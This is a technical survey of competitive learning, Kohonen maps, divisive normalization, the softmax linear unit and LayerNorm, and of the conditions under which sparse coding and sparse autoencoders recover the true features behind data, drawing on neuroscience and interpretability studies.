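David Rumelhart and David Zipser studied a simpler version in a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Their inputs are patterns of lines that are either on or off, and each unit has a total weight of one to distribute among those lines. The unit with the largest weighted sum wins. It then gives up a fraction $g$ of every weight and distributes the amount equally among the active lines:

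$$\Delta w_{ij} = g\,\frac{c_i}{n} - g\,w_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from line $i$ to the winning unit $j$, $c_i$ is 1 if the line is on and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of lines that are on. If $n$ is the same for all patterns, the weights stop changing on average when $w_{ij}$ equals $1/n$ times the probability that line $i$ is on when unit $j$ wins. The unit's weights are then proportional to the average of the patterns it wins, as in the time-of-day example.

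Rumelhart and Zipser say that "the system will find clusters if they are there", and expect less stable assignments when there are no clusters. They tested a case without clusters by arranging 16 input lines in a 4-by-4 grid and switching on two adjacent lines at a time, which gives 24 possible patterns. The patterns that each of two units responded to were scattered at first, but by 400 presentations each unit covered one half of the grid. The border between the halves was horizontal or vertical in most runs and occasionally diagonal.

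They concluded that the units had discovered the grid's two dimensions. There is something to this. The network had no information about which lines were adjacent except which ones came on together, so the compactness of each half reflects real structure in the data. But the grid contains no border, and different runs put one in different places. Rumelhart and Zipser's own analysis explains why the halves look so orderly. The most stable arrangements minimise

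$$\sum_j \frac{B_j}{N_j}$$

where $N_j$ is the number of patterns that unit $j$ captures and $B_j$ counts the overlaps between those patterns and patterns that other units capture. For two units this favours a short border and two equal halves, whatever the patterns mean.

The border varied because a square grid has several equally good divisions. This variation was a warning to the experimenters, but the time-of-day example would give no such warning, because an evenly filled line has only one stable division into four. Stability can also come from having many units. As Rumelhart and Zipser note, Stephen Grossberg proved in 1976 that a very similar system reaches a perfectly stable classification if the patterns are sparse enough or there are enough units.

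A unit can end up with more than one region even when only one unit wins each input. When four units divided the grid, three took compact squares and the fourth took two unconnected areas. This arrangement was still in place after 4,000 presentations.

In other experiments the data did contain categories, and the number of units determined which ones appeared. Rumelhart and Zipser presented the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB as patterns of dots. With two units, each learned to detect a letter in one position, the first in some runs and the second in others. With four units, each learned to detect a whole pair. When they used eight pairs, with A or B in the first position and A, B, C or D in the second, two units always distinguished the first letter and four always distinguished the second. All of these groupings were really in the data, but none was the only correct one.

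Changing which letters occurred together could override similarity of shape. Given the single letters A, B, S and E, two units grouped A with E and B with S, which look alike in the font. The experimenters then added a second letter, an A after A or B and a B after S or E. The units divided the pairs by the second letter, and when the experimenters removed the second letter, the units still grouped A with B and S with E. Such a unit would seem to represent an odd category of letter shapes, but it reflects a correlation in the training data.

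Competitive learning can also miss a category that is obvious to a person. Rumelhart and Zipser presented two units with the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6-by-6 grid, one line at a time. Each unit came to respond to three horizontal and three vertical lines, so the units did not separate the orientations. This happened because the network treats lines as similar when they share points, and a horizontal line shares a point with every vertical line but with no other horizontal line.

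The experimenters then put a second grid beside the first. It showed one fixed horizontal line whenever the main grid showed any horizontal line, and one fixed vertical line whenever the main grid showed any vertical line. A group of two units learned to distinguish these extra patterns but responded randomly without them. In a group of four, two units divided the horizontal lines between them, three each, and the other two divided the vertical lines the same way, even after the extra patterns were removed. The division between horizontal and vertical now matched a real category, but the further division into threes did not, and two groups of four units trained on the same patterns generally ended up with different threes.

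### Kohonen maps

The units in these experiments have no fixed positions relative to one another. In the self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, each unit also has a place $r_i$ on a grid, usually a line or a sheet. The nearest unit $c$ still wins, but its neighbours on the grid learn too:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \varepsilon\,h(r_i, r_c)\,(x - w_i)$$

The neighbourhood function $h$ is 1 for the winner and falls with distance on the grid, often following a bell curve. Training usually starts with a wide neighbourhood and narrows it gradually. If the neighbourhood shrinks to the winner alone, the rule becomes ordinary competitive learning.

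Because neighbours learn together, units that are close on the grid come to respond to similar inputs. This makes a map useful for displaying complicated data on a flat sheet, but it can also place units in gaps in the data. For example, suppose three units in a row are trained on two equally common values, 0 and 1, with $h$ equal to 1 for the winner, 0.5 for an adjacent unit and 0 for a unit two places away. The end units settle at 0 and 1. The middle unit moves towards 0 half the time and towards 1 the other half, so it hovers around 0.5, where there are no data. On the grid it looks like an intermediate type between the two values. Counting each unit's wins would reveal the gap, because the middle unit never wins.

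A map also distorts how common different inputs are. One might expect a region with eight times as many data points to receive eight times as many units. Ordinary competitive learning gives it only about twice as many, at least for one-dimensional data and a large number of units. An interval's contribution to the total squared error is proportional to the density of data in it times the cube of its width. The total is lowest when all intervals contribute equally, so the width must vary as the density to the power $-1/3$, and the density of units varies as

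$$(\text{density of data})^{1/3}$$

In 1986, Helge Ritter and Klaus Schulten derived that in a one-dimensional Kohonen map whose neighbourhood spans many units, the density of units is proportional to the density of the data raised to the power 2/3. A region where the data is eight times as dense would then receive four times as many units as another region of the same size. This relationship between the two densities is called the map's magnification. Its exponent depends on the algorithm, so the number of units that respond to a topic is a poor measure of how much of the data concerns it.

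In the early 2000s, Marie Cottrell, Eric de Bodt and Michel Verleysen proposed statistical tests of a map's reliability. They trained many maps on random resamples of the data and checked how much the error varied. They also recorded how often two data points landed on the same unit or on neighbouring ones. On a 10-by-10 grid, a unit and the eight around it make up 9% of the map, so a pair that lands this close in about 9% of runs is no closer than expected by chance.

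Such a test can identify neighbours that appear only by accident in one run. But like retraining an SAE, it cannot validate boundaries. In the time-of-day data, 5:50 and 6:10 a.m. would be assigned to the same unit or adjacent ones in almost every run, whether or not a boundary fell between them.

### Codes with more than one winner

When only one unit can win, each combination of properties needs its own unit. Adding more pools of competing units may not help, because they can all find the same division of the data. Mozer's *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (1990) avoids this by running the competition in stages. Each pool picks a winner, subtracts the winner's weight vector from the input it received, and passes the remainder to the next pool. The reconstruction is the sum of the winners' weight vectors. The procedure resembles matching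 pursuit, except that each winner contributes a fixed vector instead of one scaled to the input.

In Mozer's example, the data are the four corners of a rectangle, at $(-1, \pm 0.5)$ and $(1, \pm 0.5)$. Two units in the first stage settle at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, which separates left from right. Subtracting the winning unit's position from each corner leaves $(0, -0.5)$ or $(0, 0.5)$, and the second stage separates bottom from top. The two stages together give each corner a two-bit code.

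A single pool of four units could reconstruct the corners equally well, with one unit for each. Stages save more units as the number of properties grows. For ten independent two-way properties, ten stages would need 20 units if each stage picked out one property, while a single pool would need 1,024 to cover every combination.

However, a code with several winners can also divide the data arbitrarily. On the time-of-day data, a first stage of two units would settle at 1/4 and 3/4. The remainders would spread evenly from $-1/4$ to $1/4$, and the second stage would settle at $-1/8$ and $1/8$. The four sums are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, as before, and the explained variance is again 93.75%. But the second-stage unit at $-1/8$ is active both at night and in the afternoon, so it looks polysemantic. Both networks divide the data at the same points and reconstruct them identically, so the single-winner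 units look cleaner only because the competition is arranged differently.

Mozer tested the method on image compression, using 80 stages of two units on patches of 8 by 8 pixels and an extra training term that encouraged units to win equally often. At 0.75 bits per pixel, the method's signal-to-noise score was 2.15, against 1.75 for an earlier autoencoder. Mozer attributes the gain to learning discrete choices directly, whereas the autoencoder learned continuous activations that had to be rounded afterwards. The result shows that the code is efficient, but not whether its units correspond to parts of the image.

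For Spratling and Johnson (2002), in *Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning*, the important question is where inhibition acts. In most competitive networks, each unit adds up its inputs and the totals then compete. Spratling and Johnson let an active unit block its preferred inputs from reaching the other units, so the competition takes place before the addition. For two units, the basic form is

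$$y_1 = \sum_i \max(0,\; w_{i1}x_i - \alpha\,w_{i2}\,y_2)$$

and the same with the indices 1 and 2 exchanged. Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the units' activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the inhibition. Setting negative values to zero separately for each input is essential. Without it, the blocked amounts would combine into a single number subtracted from the total, and the network would be an ordinary competitive one again.

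The difference matters when one pattern contains another. Suppose one unit represents inputs a and b, with weights of 1/2 each, and a second represents a, b and c, with weights of 1/3 each. When all three inputs are on, both totals are 1, and a competition between totals can only pick a winner at random. If the units block each other's inputs instead, the second unit still receives c because the first doesn't use it, and this breaks the tie.

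Spratling and Johnson trained six units on six overlapping patterns: a, ab, abc, cd, de and def. In all 25 runs, a different unit came to represent each pattern. When they then presented a new combination, abcd, the units for ab and cd were active together, although abc shares more inputs with abcd than ab or cd does.

Where the inhibition acts may matter less than this suggests. The locally competitive algorithm also inhibits each unit's total, by an amount that depends on its overlap with other active units. Given the six patterns as atoms and a threshold of zero, it would also represent abcd as ab plus cd, because no other combination of the six reconstructs abcd exactly. The criticism applies more clearly to k-winners-take-all rules such as TopK. Spratling and Johnson also object that these rules fix the number of winners.

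Their other test resembles Rumelhart and Zipser's line experiment, except that several lines can appear at once. Each of 16 horizontal and vertical bars appears in an 8-by-8 image with probability 1/8, independently of the others. Sixteen units learned one bar each in all 25 runs, usually within 210 images. One trained network activated the wrong set of units for only 13 of 100,000 new images.

The most informative variation used 32 units for the 16 bars. The surplus units generally kept their initial weights, though a few came to slightly prefer a combination of bars. On an evenly filled line, by contrast, ordinary competitive learning gives each additional winning unit another slice of the range. A method that leaves unneeded units idle gives some evidence of how many parts the data have, but noise weakens that evidence. When Spratling and Johnson added noise to the images, the surplus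 units learned random-looking patterns, and the share of runs that found all 16 bars fell from 100% at the lowest noise level to 60% at the highest. Both of their tasks had distinct parts to find, so they don't show whether surplus units would stay idle on data that vary continuously.

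## Does divisive normalization make neurons cleaner or hide what they carry?

Competitive learning usually silences the losing units completely. Divisive normalization is a gentler form of competition, which neuroscientists use to model the visual system. Each unit's drive is raised to a power $n$ and divided by the pooled drive of its neighbours:

$$R_i = \frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j D_j^{\,n}}$$

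Here $D_i$ is the unit's drive, a weighted sum of its inputs, with negative values set to zero. The sum covers a pool of nearby units that includes the unit itself. The constant $\sigma$ prevents division by zero when nothing is active.

Suppose two units have drives of 4 and 2, and the constant is 1. With $n = 2$, the responses are 16/21 and 4/21, or about 0.76 and 0.19. With $n = 4$, they are 0.94 and 0.06, and with $n = 10$ they are 0.999 and 0.001, which is winner-take-all for most purposes. The order of the units never changes, and at low powers the responses also remain graded by how strongly the input drove each unit.

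The power alone sets the ratio between the two responses, because both have the same denominator. The division makes each unit's response depend on its neighbours. With $n = 2$, a unit with a drive of 2 responds at 0.8 when it is alone, but at 0.19 when its neighbour has a drive of 4.

### Evidence from the brain

David Heeger introduced the model in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* (1992). In it, orientation-selective cells in the striate (primary visual) cortex inhibit one another, which largely cancels the effect of contrast. If doubling an image's contrast raises the drives from 4 and 2 to 8 and 4, the responses for $n = 2$ barely change, to 0.79 and 0.20. With a fixed threshold, higher contrast would instead push more cells above it.

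The model also explains why stripes perpendicular to a cell's preferred orientation can weaken its response to the preferred stripes, even if the perpendicular stripes evoke no response on their own. They add to the denominator but not to the numerator.

According to *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, the exponent in the primary visual cortex is typically about 2, which is far from winner-take-all. Even so, a cell can sometimes look like part of a winner-take-all system. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes cells whose response to two objects sometimes matches the response to one of them alone and sometimes is a weighted average of the responses to each. A single normalization formula accounts for both, provided that the neighbouring cells prefer the same category of object. An experimenter who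 saw only the first kind of response might wrongly conclude that the cell ignores the other object.

Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) argue in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control* that normalization corrects for a statistical dependence in natural signals. They passed natural images and sounds through linear filters, each of which measures how well part of the signal matches a pattern. Even when the responses of two filters were uncorrelated, if one was large, positive or negative, the other was more likely to be large too. An image region with a strong edge, for example, tends to drive many filters at once. White noise produced no such dependence, so the filters alone could not have caused it.

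Schwartz and Simoncelli modelled the variance of each response as a constant plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared responses. Suppose the variance is $1 + 0.5L^2$, where $L$ is the response of a single neighbour. The variance is 1 when the neighbour is silent and 9 when $L$ is 4, so the typical response is three times as large in the second case. Dividing the squared response by the predicted variance removes this difference in size. They chose the weights to make responses to natural signals as independent as possible, without fitting them to recordings. The model still reproduced several effects seen in visual cells and auditory nerve fibres. For example, stripes around a visual cell's own region suppress its response more when they are parallel to its preferred orientation than when they are perpendicular.

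If this account is right, normalization makes a neuron's response cleaner by removing variation that it shares with neighbouring neurons. But that variation also carries information about contrast, so a later stage that uses contrast must get it from somewhere else.

Sinz and Bethge (2013), in *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images*, found that divisive normalization with a fixed constant left substantial dependence between responses to natural images. Contrast varies so widely that a fixed constant pushes many responses towards the formula's upper limit. In a simulation with eye movements, letting the constant adapt to recent contrast reduced the dependence almost as much as possible.

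Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, connect normalization to dictionary learning. They trained a sparse coding model on patches of natural images, and its units' responses levelled off as contrast rose, as the normalization equation predicts. The exact curve depended on how the model regulated each unit's activity. The two formulas can therefore describe similar behaviour, even though sparse coding subtracts and normalization divides.

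### Sharp tuning without inhibition

Von der Malsburg's model of the cortex used inhibition between cells to sharpen their responses. But *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe and Ferster, 2008) argues that cells in the cat's visual cortex can be sharply tuned without such inhibition. A cell's inputs change the voltage across its membrane, and the cell fires only when this voltage passes a threshold. Suppose a bar at the preferred orientation raises the voltage by 10 units, a slightly tilted bar by 7 and a strongly tilted one by 4. If reaching the threshold takes a rise of 6 units, the cell fires for the first two bars but not for the third, even though the third also raises the voltage.

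In recordings, firing rate was tuned about three times more narrowly than voltage. A linear model based on maps of the cells' receptive fields predicted broader tuning than experimenters measured from firing, by a similar factor. A threshold alone could therefore explain why the measured tuning was sharper than predicted.

Direct searches mostly failed to find the inhibition in the required form. Bars at the preferred orientation raised a cell's electrical conductance, a sign of input from other cells, by 100% or more. Perpendicular bars rarely raised it by more than 25%, which may be too little to suppress an unwanted response. When experimenters inactivated the local cortical circuit by cooling it or stimulating it electrically, the cell's remaining input had orientation tuning similar to that of the intact cell.

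Priebe and Ferster also explain the suppression caused by perpendicular stripes differently, tracing it to the cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex. The responses of these cells level off at high contrast and cannot fall below zero. The suppression starts as soon as the response does, which leaves no time for an inhibitory circuit in the cortex to act. It also occurs with stimuli that flicker too fast for most cortical cells to follow. Adding perpendicular stripes even reduces the inhibition that a cortical cell receives. The normalization equation may therefore describe the responses correctly even if cortical cells don't suppress one another.

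A selective neuron is therefore weak evidence of competition, and its selectivity does not show that its input is selective. But input too weak to reach the threshold produces no spikes, so cells that receive only the spikes cannot use what the threshold removed. In artificial networks, activity that looks negligible can still have an effect.

### The softmax linear unit

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) of Elhage and colleagues was an attempt to build competition into a language model. It changes the MLP layers, which are the parts of a language model that contain its neurons. The usual activation function in these layers, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. With SoLU, the number also depends on the other neurons:

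$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is the softmax, a form of divisive normalization with an exponential in place of the power and without the constant. Inputs of 4 and 2 give outputs of about 3.52 and 0.24, a ratio of about 15. Doubling both inputs raises the ratio to about 109, but would leave it unchanged under Heeger's equation. SoLU therefore comes closer to winner-take-all as its inputs grow.

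A feature that lies along one neuron's axis, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), loses most of it. Training therefore favors giving important features their own neurons, which might make those neurons monosemantic.

To test this, some of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it and spent one or two minutes looking for an explanation. The neuron passed if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes.

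In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. This smaller rise amounts to about five neurons out of 60 and could easily be chance, but the gap across the four smaller sizes is much too large for that. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, but they did not test this.

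The rating covered only strong activations, where competition has the least to remove. A neuron can therefore pass the test and still respond weakly to many unrelated things. The rating also left out texts that contained the supposed concept but did not activate the neuron. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, especially for architectures that encourage large activations to be monosemantic.

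Other evidence that some neurons became clearer does not depend on the rating. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the predicted next token can be read almost directly from its weights. One SoLU neuron was active on text in base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its weights raised the probability of more such strings and lowered the probability of common English words, so its activations and its effect on the output supported the same interpretation. In larger models, the researchers found separate neurons in early layers for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They had made almost no progress on neurons in the early layers of ordinary models.

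### What LayerNorm restores

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then followed SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With this change, SoLU models of every size performed like ordinary models within 5% of their own size.

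They had added LayerNorm in the hope of making training easier, but came to suspect that it also let superposition back in. LayerNorm gives the same result if every value in its input is multiplied by the same positive number. The softmax divides all of a layer's values by the same sum, so LayerNorm cancels that division:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

The division that makes SoLU competitive changes the activations a researcher sees before LayerNorm, but the next layer would receive the same values if each neuron computed $x\,e^x$ independently. The network still differs from one with GeLU, because the exponential favours concentrated activity and LayerNorm's own division is another form of normalization.

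Four neurons are enough to show how a feature might stay hidden. Suppose one feature uses only the first neuron, and another is spread over the second and fourth. The table omits the learned scale and offset that usually follow LayerNorm.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread-out only | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0.37, 0, 0.37) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
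| Both | (4, 1, 0, 1) | (3.58, 0.04, 0, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.60, −0.57) |

When the spread-out feature is alone, its activations after SoLU are about a tenth of the first feature's, so a list of strong activations would omit them. LayerNorm then enlarges them, so the next layer can read the feature easily. When both features are present, the spread-out one almost disappears, leaving a difference of only 0.03 between the second and third neurons. Elhage and colleagues propose that real models have the same two tiers of features. Those aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when the aligned ones are absent.

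The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out activity and recovered when LayerNorm could rescale it, as one would expect if the network needed features in superposition. But LayerNorm may have restored performance only by making training easier, which was the original reason for adding it.

More direct evidence comes from comparing activations before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, the researchers found many more examples unrelated to the interpretation after LayerNorm, particularly among weak activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, by whether they fitted that interpretation. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated after LayerNorm than before. This was an informal check of a single neuron,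 and the researcher knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after.

Although LayerNorm hid some of what neurons carry, it may also account for some of SoLU's apparent benefit. In a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between that of the ordinary model and that of the SoLU model.

SoLU probably led the network to align some features with neurons while making others harder to see. That may be a good tradeoff for a researcher who wants to find some understandable neurons, but it is a worse one for a researcher who wants to know that a layer contains nothing else important.

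### Later tests and successors

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested what SoLU does to a network's representations. They joined the early layers of one small language model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. Feeding SoLU activations into a GeLU model did more damage than the reverse at every layer they tried. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, a SoLU model can perform about as well as a GeLU model while its hidden layers carry less information. But their models had only three or four layers, so the result may not hold for large ones.

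In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU and LayerNorm to small image-recognition networks. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in two MobileNet designs but by only about 1% in another design, ConvNeXt. They interpret a large drop as a sign that a network relies on interference between features. In one of the MobileNet designs, however, the features overlapped more after training with SoLU than without it, so the competition did not separate them. This was a harsher test than the original test of SoLU, because SoLU acted on the output of each whole block of layers, but it shows that LayerNorm cannot always restore the lost accuracy.

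SoLU did not become a standard part of language models. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a SoLU model to test automatic descriptions of neurons because its neurons were easier to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models uncommon and reports that the descriptions became less accurate in later layers. Much of the research on superposition moved to SAEs, which can describe a network without changing how it was trained.

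Researchers continued to pursue networks designed to be interpretable, but in other ways. Barez and colleagues infer from the LayerNorm problem that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place, which is a reason to constrain the whole network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by setting the vast majority of a model's weights to zero. The parts of the model needed for a given task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. But such models are extremely inefficient to train and run and, according to the paper, are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a trade-off between capability and interpretability.

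The closest successor to SoLU is *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), which trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and applied TopK inside each MLP layer, so that at most 8 of the layer's 8,192 neurons could be active on a token. TopK sets the neurons that lose this competition to exactly zero, so later rescaling cannot restore their activity.

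Their neurons had an average auto-interpretability score of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.67, so the extra neurons alone do not explain the result. The neurons also mattered to the output. In 14 of 15 further test cases, a set of at most 50 neurons was enough to give the model's prediction at least 95% of its original probability. But the scoring procedure favoured texts with stronger activations, so it may have missed some unrelated weak responses.

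This clarity required eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, superposition returned, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons.

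## When does competition recover the features that generated the data?

When features overlap, each latent's drive includes unwanted contributions from features other than its own. Competition can remove these contributions correctly. Mathematicians have proved that if data meet certain conditions, their sparsest description uses exactly the features that generated them. When the data don't meet those conditions, competition can merge features that were separate in the data.

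### Known atoms

Suppose first that the atoms are known and only the activations are missing. An input is the exact sum of $k$ atoms, each scaled by its activation, and the task is to find the combination that uses the fewest atoms. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) describe this as a classical problem of combinatorial search, because the direct approach is to try every subset. If 20 of 3,200 atoms are active, there are about $5 \times 10^{51}$ subsets of that size. A useful theory has to show that the sparsest code is the true one and that a practical method can find it.

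David Donoho and Michael Elad proved both in 2003. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, between any two different atoms of length one. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

then no other combination of $k$ or fewer atoms produces the same input, and the code with the lowest total activity is the true one.

An input has at most one code with $k$ or fewer atoms if $(2k-1)\mu$ is less than one. If two different codes of this size gave the same input, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that adds up to zero. The other atoms, at most $2k-1$ of them, would then have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Along that atom's direction, each of them can contribute at most $\mu$ times as much as it does, so together they contribute too little to cancel it.

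The bound requires overlaps below 1 when one feature is active, below 1/3 when two are active, and below about 0.026 when 20 are. The dictionary of three atoms in the plane, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, has a largest overlap of 0.8, so it meets the bound only for inputs with one active feature. This is why ideal competition could replace the true code $d_1 + d_3$ with a code that included $d_2$ and had a lower penalty.

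When there are many more features than dimensions, the bound guarantees very little. In any arrangement of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.098, so the bound can cover at most five active features. If the directions are random, the largest overlap is typically about 0.5, and the bound covers only one active feature.

But this is a worst-case guarantee, which must hold even for inputs that combine the most similar atoms. Most random dictionaries allow recovery with far more active features. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the standard condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements:

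$$n \ge C\,k \log(m/k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions, $m$ is the number of atoms and $C$ is a constant. For 3,200 atoms and 20 active features, $k \log(m/k)$ is about 101, so 100 dimensions would be near the limit if $C$ were close to one.

Noise also makes recovery harder. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) point out that the search for a sparse code is generally unstable, because a small change in the input can change which atoms the code uses. They prove that recovery can still be stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

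### Unknown atoms

An SAE has to learn the atoms as well as the activations. Hillar and Sommer prove that this problem can also have a unique solution. They assume that every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a combination of the others. Then, given enough varied inputs, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every input exactly from at most $k$ atoms must match the original, except for the order and scale of its atoms. The theorem doesn't depend on the training method, so if an SAE satisfied these conditions, the form of competition would not affect which features it found.

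The case of two active features shows why this works. Inputs that combine atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that combine atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet along the direction of atom 1. Another dictionary would also need two atoms to cover each plane, and it could cover all the planes without extra atoms only if its atoms lay on the lines where the planes meet. If atoms 1 and 2 always occurred together, their inputs would all lie in one plane, and other pairs of directions in that plane could fit the data equally well.

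If the activations are random, the theorem needs at most $k+1$ inputs for every possible combination of $k$ atoms. That is 135 inputs for 10 atoms with two active, and about $10^{53}$ for 3,200 atoms with 20 active. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem's other conditions were later relaxed. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals (2016)* shows that some or all of the atoms can be recoverable from noisy data even if some sets of $2k$ atoms are dependent or the learner assumes too large a dictionary.

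The theorems still assume a dictionary that reconstructs the data almost perfectly with the right number of active atoms. An SAE that leaves a third of the variance unexplained does not meet that condition. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a single-pass encoder cannot in general compute the required codes, even with the right atoms.

### Proofs about sparse autoencoders

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE that has no offsets or activity penalty and whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. In this analysis, the features are never negative and occur independently. If they are so rare that almost no input contains more than one, and no two of their directions overlap positively, the SAE with the lowest error recovers them fully. This solution is unique when the number of latents equals the number of features.

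The theorem holds because, when only one feature is present, every other latent has a drive of zero or less. ReLU sets those latents to zero, so no latent has to inhibit another. But the assumption that no two features overlap positively is strong. At most 200 directions in 100 dimensions can satisfy it, so the theorem cannot apply to a network that stores thousands of features in such a space.

When several features are present, the SAE may return the wrong activations even if its atoms are right. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, a network stores feature 1 along one axis and features 2 and 3 in opposite directions along another. Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the stored vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 is missing. The SAE can't recover the true strengths because the network stored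 only the difference between features 2 and 3, which many pairs of strengths could produce. It returns the sparsest pair, in which only feature 2 is present.

The encoder can add its own errors. In a second example, three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The sparsest exact code for the stored vector is 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

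Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features per input, as long as the number per input stays fixed as the total number of features grows. The features' directions may overlap slightly, positively or negatively. The main restriction is that, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular second feature must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the total number of features. For 10,000 features, that means well below 1%, and a city and the country it is in would probably occur together too often to meet this limit. Under these conditions, the data have a smallest valid dictionary, and any other valid dictionary can only split the smallest one's features into parts.

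Chen and colleagues also prove that one training method finds the features. It sets each latent's offset so that the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. If the feature directions are random, the features are about equally common, and there are enough latents, each feature ends up with at least one latent pointing almost exactly along it.

Surprisingly, competition between latents plays no part in this proof. Chen and colleagues scale the SAE's output down almost to zero, so the latents have no effect on one another's training. A latent that happens to start close to one feature is active mainly when that feature is present, and each training step then moves it closer. But relying on lucky starting positions is expensive. The number of latents must be at least about

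$$n\,(1/p)^{1/h^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs on which a latent is active and $h$ measures how strong a feature is when present. With $p = 0.01$ and three equally strong features per input, $1/h^2$ is 3, so the theory asks for a million latents per feature.

In experiments where the latents shared a reconstruction, fewer than three latents per feature were enough to recover the features. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for it, and the remaining error no longer pushes other latents towards the same feature. This is good evidence that competition can discover features, since here it distributed latents among features that the experimenters had put in the data.

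The experiments also supported the restriction on co-occurrence. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 6%, and recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. Rare features were also harder to learn. When half of the features were less than 30% as common as the rest, a method that aimed for every latent to be active on the same share of inputs missed many more features. Setting different targets for different groups of latents helped.

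### An experiment with 3,200 features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common SAEs recover known features when there are many more features than dimensions. The artificial data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. That is 32 features per dimension, whereas earlier tests on artificial data typically used about two. Features were active independently of one another, with random positive strengths, and an average of 20 were active per input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active per input.

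The comparison covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries together, so its first latents must also reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own.

In the first version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent's atom with a cosine similarity (the overlap between two directions after scaling both to length one) above 0.8.

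A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much of the variance with the wrong atoms. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, which accounts for 11% of its squared length. Matching pursuit would remove a similar share of the remainder at each further step, leaving about $0.89^{20}$, or 10%, after 20 steps. Even a dictionary unrelated to the true features could therefore explain about 90% of the variance, given a good enough method of choosing atoms.

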